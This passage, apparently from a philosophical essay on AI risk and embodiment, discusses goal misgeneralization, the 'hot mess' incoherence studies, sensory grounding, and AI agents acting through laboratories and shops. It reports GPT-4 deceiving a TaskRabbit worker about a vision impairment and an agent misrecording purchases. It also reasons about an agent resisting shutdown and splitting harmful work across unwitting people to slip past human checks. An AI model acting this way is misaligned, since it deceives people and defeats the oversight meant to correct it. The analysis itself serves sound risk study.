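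Preferring simple descriptions does not rule out the perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the reversed description is about as simple as the original. Another degenerate description, which gives a score of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, is among the simplest. They also argue, less formally, that the description people would find reasonable is more complicated than these because it has to include the strength of each human bias.

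Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. A system that watched a warehouse owner keep his shelves full might conclude that he wants them empty but is bad at emptying them, and so empty them for him. To avoid this, the system needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rationally they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. Taking the intentional stance involves such an assumption, because it means treating a system as acting rationally on its desires.

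This result makes the agent no safer and, as it stands, no harder to predict, because its goal is undetermined even when its behaviour is fully known. The two descriptions disagree only about what would happen if someone changed the planner and kept the reward. With an ordinary maximising planner, a reward for full shelves would lead the agent to keep them full, and the negative of that reward would lead it to empty them. Almost everyone would expect full shelves, but that expectation relies on an assumption about how the agent plans as well as on its record.

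### The coin that moved

A more common difficulty is that the training data fit several goals, and the difference shows up only later. Networks can fail here by losing their ability altogether. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026), models trained to add were close to perfect on numbers like those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on numbers beyond it. That kind of failure would be welcome in a dangerous system, but the coin-collecting agent kept its skill.

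Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained that agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. A program generated 100,000 levels, so the agent couldn't do well by memorising a few. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but in testing the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach.

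The agent generally ran on to the end of the level, but it often picked up the coin because the coin was in its way. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent gets the coin without seeking it, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who looked only at the success rate could easily have thought the agent was after the coin.

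The rewards in training also fitted two other goals, reaching the wall and moving right. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. However, the estimates from the critic, which predicts future reward, were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different targets other than the coin. There may be no good answer to what this agent's goal was, but anyone who had seen the wall test could predict where it would go.

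In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so the network's own tendencies determined the choice fairly consistently.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in other systems, using a behavioural definition of a goal. One agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one instead, although it could observe its negative rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck,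 which was a better outcome than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

They also gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. In each example, the model had to ask the user for two unknown values. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It seemed to have learned that it should ask at least one question before answering. The model had picked up the wrong goal from its prompt alone, without reinforcement learning.

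More varied training helps a good deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that agents become more robust when training automatically concentrates on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible score. Such methods can search only the situations the training program can produce. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that on a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One proposed safeguard is to grade each step of a model's reasoning, but the survey notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective.

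### Systematic and erratic errors

The game-playing agents repeatedly failed in the same way, but language models often fail less predictably. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that prompts can steer them in mutually inconsistent ways from one session to the next. An agent with a standing instruction and a memory should be more consistent, but its behavior might still change over time.

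Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that fears of a misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent". Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on Earth, yet he calls them "a hot mess" of irrational behaviour and changing objectives. He asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, machines and organisations by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. Those that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

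Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose the warehouse owner wants 500 boxes. An agent that ends every month with 520 has an average squared error of 400, all from bias. An agent that alternates between 480 and 520 has the same average squared error, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

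The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably.

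Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AIs steadily pursuing goals that developers reward by mistake, because they believe their tasks contained no meaningful reward mistakes and so couldn't measure that risk.

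In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller ones'. He also points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model that rarely errs can still score very high on it. He doesn't see why a high score should stop such a model from pursuing a goal against his interests. In the comments, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that they had overstated the work's implications for alignment. They revised their summary but stood by the finding about longer reasoning.

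*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a rival explanation for that finding too. Hägele and colleagues had compared long and short attempts at the same question to make sure they weren't only measuring difficulty, but the critique suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models.

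In a comment on RobertM's post, David Johnston gives the best reason to think the results bear on risk at all. He argues that a highly capable system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, because it can work out the best route to that goal. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind, though he calls this evidence "extremely weak". Another commenter adds that scatter can be deliberate, since the best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a good opponent is to choose at random.

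I think the reassuring reading has a bigger problem, because the measure compares separate runs. The warehouse agent might hoard boxes in one run and sell them all in the next, getting round the owner's attempts to stop it both times. Most of its error would be variance, even though both runs would be dangerous. One of the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are correlated. The sceptic needs evidence that models can't keep steering towards a wrong outcome within a run, and this study doesn't provide it.

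### When erratic behaviour protects people

If an agent can't stick to a plan, people are safer from any plan that takes many steps. Suppose resisting shutdown takes 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 5% chance of straying from the plan. If it never corrects itself, its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it corrects four out of five lapses, the chance of straying for good falls to 1% per step, and its chance of finishing rises to about 37%. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. Out of a thousand copies that never corrected themselves, about six would still be expected to succeed.

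Developers have good reason to reduce this protection. A comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that incoherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but would also struggle to compete in the marketplace with coherent ones. METR found that some agents can now get through a day's programming, so they can already stay on task for a long time. A comment on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that humans control the Earth even though they sabotage themselves, so a system doesn't need to be perfectly coherent to dominate others.

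Erratic agents can also do a lot of harm without any plan. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises the concern that a society could put unreliable agents into everything and then be unable to cope with the stream of outages and small disasters. It distinguishes between agents that lose track of something they read earlier, agents that never look for information they need, and agents whose values are wrong. It also proposes repeating the safety information just before a decision as a test. If that corrects the behaviour, the agent had only lost track. The post predicts that losing track explains most erratic failures, but nobody had run the test when the post appeared.

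If an agent is steady but its goal is unclear, its steadiness doesn't protect the owner, though it does make experiments worthwhile. The permeable wall test showed where the CoinRun agent would go without settling what its goal was about, and the warehouse owner could learn a good deal by feeding the agent false stock numbers or blocking a supplier. But these tests cover only situations somebody thinks of, and the owner can't safely test the one in which the agent could resist and win.

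## What images and video add without action

Suppose the warehouse owner mounts cameras above the shelves and lets the agent watch, but the agent can't move the cameras or touch anything. It might still learn to do three things that text and a stock number didn't teach it: connect the word "box" to the objects on the shelves, predict how those objects behave, and tell what its own actions would change. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that watching alone can even teach a creature to see.

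### Kittens on a carousel

Their best-known evidence comes from kittens. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs on a carousel in the light. One kitten walked freely and pulled the other, which couldn't walk, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks Held and Hein tested them on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, while those that had only ridden showed no sign of it. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop visual skills.

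To check whether riding had simply made the kittens slow to react to anything they saw, Hein and colleagues (1970) let each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later coped with the cliff only when they used the walking eye.

But other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had merely paid less attention. In their experiment, kittens that couldn't walk around learned to judge depth if they had toy cars to watch, but not if they had similar exposure to light and less to interest them. Attention could also explain the one-eye result, if the kittens paid less attention while riding.

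Even if we accept its result, the carousel experiment tests the effect of action, not of having a body, since the riding kitten had a body but couldn't control what it saw next. The warehouse agent can act in this sense without a body, because its orders change the stock number it will read.

### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on a practical grasp of how sensations change with movement. For example, the image on your retina expands when you walk forward and goes blank when you blink. They call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. To illustrate, they imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables. The engineers can't make sense of the screens until they press buttons and observe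 what changes.

A network that learns only from recorded video can learn that views expand, but not that its own commands expanded them, so by O'Regan and Noë's standard it doesn't see. Some machines do have the kind of knowledge they require. Their example is a missile that tracks an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the image of the target shifts right, and the guidance system adjusts for this. They describe a working system like this as having mastery of its sensorimotor contingencies, the ways its input changes as it moves. They allow that a machine could be visually aware if it also used this mastery for thought and planning. A critic who adopts their theory can therefore deny that a model trained only on recorded video sees, but can't rule out sight in every system without a living body.

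### Words from a child's camera

Researchers can more easily test whether watching can connect words to objects. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period. The network turned video frames and transcribed speech into vectors. Training made the vectors of a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't.

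Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, give the quantity that training reduces. For N pairs of frames and utterances, it is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

The vector for frame i is vᵢ, and the vector for utterance j is uⱼ. Their product measures how alike they are, and τ, which Vong and Lake set to 0.07, determines how much small differences in similarity count. A corresponding formula starts from the utterances instead of the frames. Suppose a picture of a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to "look at the ball" and 0.1 to "time for lunch", and these are the only two choices. The fraction in square brackets is then about 0.95, so the network already gives the right match a high probability, and training on this example changes the network little.

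In the test, the network had to match a word to one of four pictures from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the training data so that speech and pictures no longer matched, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. But on pictures of single objects against white backgrounds, the child-trained network scored only 34.7%, while CLIP was almost perfect. The child-trained network also associated the word "hand" with sand, because people mainly talked about hands while the child was playing in sand.

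Vong and Lake repeated the study with about 500 hours of video from three children. On a new test with 41 kinds of object, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%, depending on the child. In the videos that led to the lowest score, the parents often discussed things that the camera didn't show.

This learning is close to Harnad's 1990 proposal to attach names to features that a system had learned from its sensors. It also shows that a network can learn to match many words to objects without acting. But the network benefited from somebody else's actions, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge. The child turned towards interesting things, and adults named what he was playing with. Verbs are also harder to learn this way. Vong and Lake point out that "run" and "jump" are mostly paired with blurred frames.

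### Ratings of touch and movement

A system might recognise a box and still know little about what it is like to carry one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by having four models rate about 4,400 words. Some questions asked how pleasant or exciting a word is, for example, and others asked how much a person experiences something, such as a flower, by smelling it or by moving their torso. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

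The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons that weren't directly about the senses or movement. They did so in only 4 of 24 comparisons about the senses and 2 of 20 about movement, and GPT-4 accounted for all six. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest for qualities that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage. It explained 26% of the variation in the advantage of Google's Gemini, which had also learned from images, over Google's text-only PaLM.

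The models in each pair differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the images caused the improvement. Language may also already carry so much sensory information that researchers can't cleanly separate the two, a difficulty Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*.

These models are now old, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a similar rating task, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. But when the models had to list whatever came to mind about abstract words such as "justice", no model's correlation with people was above 0.37, while the ceiling was above 0.9. The models produced more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings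 less often. So the newer models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. The match between its sensory and motor ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72 without any new sensory contact. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped far less, so the model may have partly learned how to fill in this kind of questionnaire. Before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini's visual ratings correlated slightly negatively with people's, even though the model accepts images.

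Ratings like these are weak evidence about danger in either direction, because they measure how well a model reports human bodily experience. The warehouse agent could badly misjudge how strongly people associate boxes with their arms and still order the right number of boxes.

### From watching to planning

Predicting how objects move is more relevant to competence. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a network that learned from internet video by filling in missing parts. It predicts a compressed description of each missing part instead of every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details. *World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that the network was trained on more than a million hours of video. The network scored 77.3% on a test of recognising movements and 39.7%, with five guesses allowed, on a test of predicting what a person filmed in a kitchen would do next.

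Tests of physical understanding often don't require a model to choose an action. IntPhys 2 uses videos of possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing while behind a screen. Physics-IQ compares a model's continuation of a real video with what the camera recorded next. A model could do well on both by learning what usually happens next.

That isn't enough for planning. Suppose the warehouse cameras show an amber light flashing whenever the loading door opens, because one button controls both. The agent could predict the door from the light every time. But if it gained control of the light alone and switched it on, the door wouldn't respond. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

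P(door opens | light flashes) = 1

P(door opens | do(light flashes)) = P(door opens)

where "do" means that someone sets the light directly instead of just seeing it flash. One try would reveal the difference. More footage would reveal it only if it included somebody else's try, such as an electrician testing the light. A manual could also explain the wiring. Passive learners can therefore pick up a good deal about causes from other people's experiments, but they can't run the one they need.

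The second stage of V-JEPA 2's training suggests that a system may need few experiments after training on enough video. Researchers trained the network further on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to teach it the effects of each movement. It could then plan how a real arm should grasp and move objects in unfamiliar settings, without a reward or any training on the specific task. Other people had collected the robot recordings, which amounted to about one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video.

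The tasks were modest, and the researchers supplied the intermediate goals. Still, watching was useful for action, because it provided most of what the network learned from. The 62 hours were also important, because they taught the network what commands do.

### Interaction without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that an agent must interact with its surroundings to understand causes, but deny that it needs a body to do so. They define intelligence by four abilities: motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text so well. To understand causes, an agent must act, perceive what changes and act again, in surroundings with consistent rules, which software can provide. For example, an agent that deletes a file and sees a program stop working has learned something about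 what the program depends on. They argue that motivation and learning from experience don't need a body either.

Ma and Narayanan go too far in claiming that a program without interaction can't generalise beyond its training. Vong and colleagues' network had at least some success with pictures quite unlike the child's recordings it was trained on. Ma and Narayanan's main argument doesn't need that claim. It depends more on their list of four abilities, to which a critic could add physical intuition. They cite systems that learned about gravity from visual input alone, but concede that "an embodied sensory experience may be the only tractable way" to model physical intuition. They reply that an agent working in a digital environment doesn't need it.

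They also expected artificial intelligence to appear first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. That expectation now looks doubtful, since agents without bodies can already complete a day's programming work.

### What the critic can still withhold

Training on images would weaken the embodiment critic's argument about reference. If the agent learned to connect the word "box" with pictures of boxes, the word would have some of the direct sensory connection that Harnad found missing in language models. Harnad also wants a speaker to be able to handle objects, and an enactivist would add that boxes still don't matter to the agent. But better reference would not by itself make the agent better at achieving its goals.

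Images and video would improve an agent's predictions. An agent that manages stock could see water dripping towards the bottom row of boxes and order replacements before a clerk reported wet cardboard. It could also notice half-empty shelves when the stock record listed 500 items, so it would rely less on a faulty record. The same predictive skill would help a misaligned agent work out when the building was likely to be empty.

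The critic can argue that a system that has only watched doesn't know what its own actions would change. This is a serious limitation, because such a system could foresee that its owner was about to switch it off and have no idea how to prevent it. But the limitation doesn't apply to the warehouse agent, which places orders, sends messages and sees the results. It may never learn how hard to grip a box, but if its owner tried to stop it, knowing how suppliers, staff and software respond to what it writes would be more useful, and it can learn that by writing to them.

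## Reaching the physical world through people, software and laboratories

When the warehouse agent orders boxes, it only sends a few lines of text. A worker at the supplier takes the boxes off a shelf, a driver delivers them, and a clerk at the warehouse scans and stacks them, which raises the inventory number. When customers buy some, the number falls and the agent orders again.

Part of this causal loop consists of cardboard boxes, but the agent needs only some intelligence to keep it going, not hands or a sense of touch. Suppose that the number is 430, deliveries take three days and the agent reads the number every morning. If it responded only to the number, it would order 70 boxes on three mornings in a row and end up with 640. To avoid this, it has to remember what it has already ordered.

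The agent's contact with boxes is an example of borrowed grounding, which is contact with the physical world that a system has only through people, software or machines. The agent relies on others for both the meaning of its words and the skill to lift the boxes.

### Borrowed meaning and borrowed skill

Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. In a 1975 essay he explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people in a community can recognise elms and everyone else can use the word by relying on them. He thought many words were like a steamship, which needs a crew, but that philosophers had treated them like hammers, which one person can use alone.

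If Putnam is right, the agent might mean boxes by "box" because the clerks who use the word can recognise them. But Putnam had at least seen trees, and Harnad's objection to purely indirect grounding concerns a speaker that has never seen anything.

Borrowed skill is the use of other people's manual work and judgement. Putnam could have got an elm for his garden by phoning a nursery, whose staff would have picked out the right sapling and dug the hole. Someone who orders item 4471 from a catalogue borrows the same kind of skill, and will receive the item even if they have no idea what it is.

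The agent's words can get their meaning from people who wrote decades ago, but physical skill has to come from someone who is there now. That person may arrive late, ask what the work is for, or refuse to do it. Borrowed skill matters more to the argument about danger because the agent needs it to get physical tasks done, such as putting boxes on shelves.

The education writer Downes makes a related point against Dreyfus, suggesting that we think of computer networks as an extension of the body, since people can use them to operate distant machines and can suffer real losses through them. The agent has no body for the network to extend, so a follower of Dreyfus need not accept that it has any skills. But a distant machine responds to a valid command the same way whether or not the sender has a body.

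### Laboratories that take written orders

The best-documented loops of this kind are in laboratories. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that looked up chemical procedures, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and carried out two well-known reactions. When its code used the wrong name for a function of the heating equipment, Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected the error. People still had to move the sample plates between instruments.

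Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much larger loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robotic arms move samples between instruments. The task was to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells, using a green fluorescent protein as the test case. GPT-5 designed plates that each tested 78 mixtures four times. A program rejected designs that the equipment couldn't carry out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls such designs "paper experiments". The robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein resulted, and software sent the figures back to GPT-5 for the next round.

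Six rounds took six months. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, while OpenAI reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, about 40% below the previous record of $698.

GPT-5 noticed in a table of first-round results that identical mixtures were giving very different amounts of protein, and reported this in its notes. The problem was partly physical, because the machines couldn't dispense some of the liquids precisely and some ingredients came out of solution. Staff had to test the liquids by hand and change them. The typical spread within a plate then fell to 17%, from more than 40% in the cases GPT-5 had criticised.

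The staff also loaded the supplies, bought chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested and, partway through, improved the DNA and the cell extract that went into every mixture. The $422 figure comes from small test tubes that people prepared by hand. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can steer a physical process over thousands of trials, but not how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. OpenAI accepts that such work still needs experienced operators.

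Newer systems have taken over more of the work. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instruments through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes Eve, a robot scientist now equipped with language models, which chooses questions about yeast, recommends experiments to answer them and evaluates the results.

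Google's agents work from a continually updated digital model of the laboratory bench. It records where the robot's arm is, how much liquid each well holds and how many pipette tips are left. Software uses the model to check for collisions before the robot moves. According to 科学网's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026), the system once concluded that it had found a better molecule for recognising a particular protein, but a control experiment showed that the molecule wasn't recognising the protein at all. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. A good experiment can correct a system's false belief about molecules even if the system has never touched any, though Google's researchers still review the designs and supervise the robot.

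### People as hands

An agent that runs a shop without robots has to ask people to do the physical work. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. Claudius could search the web, set prices, chat with customers and message Andon Labs' staff to ask them to restock the fridge. Anthropic reports that Claudius kept track of the stock and reordered when items ran low, much as the warehouse agent does.

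Claudius was a bad shopkeeper in other ways. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is a clear example of the kind of error embodiment critics describe, since Claudius failed to account for having no body. But the shop kept running, because people were already making the deliveries.

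Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a rule that Claudius must look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. But people still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had no means of paying, so a human had to check every purchase. When Claudius was about to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids this, and the agents dropped the plan. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Wall Street Journal reporters, who also had a machine to test, talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

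Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and, without being told to, hired staff. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company's explanation for the hiring: "because Luna knew that she needed them".

One of those employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, and company staff reviewed and carried out the decision. This fits poorly with co-founder Lukas Petersson's claim to Fortune in June that Andon Labs' agents ran businesses with no human decision-makers. The shop has also never made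 a profit, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a visitor's report that it had no customers.

The company's café in Stockholm shows more clearly that staff contribute practical sense as well as physical labour. An agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that when the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These are failures of the practical sense that Dreyfus thought machines would lack. But the eggs did arrive, and the baristas' practical sense kept the café open.

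In the best-known story of an AI getting a person to act for it, the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine went back to the transcripts and found that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, though in the popular version it came up with the idea itself. The researchers had also supplied a credit card, the name Mary Brown and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and they passed GPT-4's messages to the worker. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reportedly claimed to have a vision impairment. When it lost track of the task halfway through, the researchers reminded it that the worker could solve the puzzle.

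The test is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could devise such a plan. It is better evidence of how easily the worker was persuaded, since the worker was suspicious enough to ask but then accepted a one-line excuse. The account and the credit card don't make the story less relevant to the warehouse agent, because its owner gives it both so that it can do its job.

### Skill that text did not carry

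All these agents relied on people who already had the necessary skills. Teaching a skill through text is harder, as the largest experiment on the subject found. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five biology tasks chosen for their relevance to misuse.

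On the trial's main measure, four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference. Yet METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from that period, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a movement should look like.

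The models may still have helped. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models tested are also more than a year old.

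Even taken at face value, the result protects people only from agents that must rely on beginners. An agent with money can look for an expert, as Luna and Mona looked for shop assistants and baristas who could already do the work. However, an expert is more likely than a novice to realise what the work is for, and might call the police. An agent that wants help with a harmful project therefore has to find someone skilled enough to do the work who either doesn't recognise its purpose or doesn't mind. That is a real obstacle, and it comes from what people understand about the work, regardless of how much the agent understands.

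### Whose understanding it is

A critic can accept that AI agents can act through shops and laboratories and still argue that the understanding belongs to the clerks, the baristas and the engineers who built the robots. On this view, the warehouse agent does not pursue boxes as a goal any more than a shopping list does.

The clerks and drivers supply the skill, including the knowledge of what boxes are, but the level at which the stock settles depends on the agent. Unlike a shopping list, the agent can find another source when the first one is unavailable. Changing one part of the loop at a time shows which part determines the outcome. If equally competent strangers replaced all the clerks and drivers, the stock would still settle at 500. If the owner's instruction to the agent said 5,000 by mistake, the same clerks, with the same understanding of boxes, would start filling the aisles.

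The critic's claim also becomes less comforting as machines take over the steps that people used to do. A robot that dispenses liquid doesn't understand proteins any better than GPT-5 does. The critic may be right to trace the system's abilities back to the understanding of the engineers who designed the robot, but engineers who finished their work two years ago won't notice a strange order today.

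### Cutting the loop

The critic's more practical reply is that people can break the loop wherever they notice something wrong. Somebody would ask why so many boxes were arriving, and the clerks would stop filling the aisles. An employee stopped the onion contract in the same way. The agent's dependence on people also gives them power over it, since a warehouse agent can't stack anything if its staff walk out.

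How much protection this gives depends on how many people are involved and how much each can see. Suppose five people handle an order the owner would object to, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the problem and speaking up. The chance that nobody does is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If machines take over three of the five jobs, that chance rises to 0.7², or 49%. If all five people stay but each sees so little of the whole that their chance of noticing and speaking up falls to 5%, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With these figures, splitting up the work removes more protection than automating most of it. The calculation assumes the five people's chances are independent, which they wouldn't be if everyone relied on the same stock record, since one false entry could mislead them all.

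People can do separate parts of a project without conspiring. Businesses split up work to save money, and strangers who never meet take on small tasks through online job sites. One person could rent a storage unit, another could accept deliveries there and a third could pay the invoices, with each believing it was an ordinary job.

But someone has to coordinate the separate tasks, and agents have been weak at this. Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists send requests to an agent called Vendo, which was supposed to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before. Petersson said that it was very good at a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. Hong and colleagues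 likewise point out that their participants did the laboratory tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. However, coordination depends on memory and planning, and the agents that METR tested in November can already stay on task through a day's programming, so embodiment critics have no particular reason to expect this weakness to last.

Automation can also add points at which an agent's actions can be stopped. A laboratory robot can keep a video and a log of everything it does, as Google's does, and software can refuse an order faster than a clerk can read it. Anthropic withheld the means of payment from Claudius so that a person would see every purchase, and Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself so that nobody's livelihood depends on an agent's judgement alone. These checks catch only the problems their designers anticipated. The program that screened GPT-5's designs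 tested whether they were scientifically valid and whether the robots could carry them out, but not whether the results were desirable.

Some human steps are already close to disappearing. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes students repairing automated laboratories remotely. If a student can fix a fault by typing commands from home, an agent with the same access could try the same. Other steps will take longer to remove. Petersson joked that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning no interface through which software can operate one. Removing each step also removes a person who might have noticed something that nobody had asked them to look for. A clerk would wonder about 5,000 boxes of paper clips without being told to supervise the agent, but a robot would raise the alarm only if somebody had designed it to.

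## Which notion of goal each step of the risk argument needs

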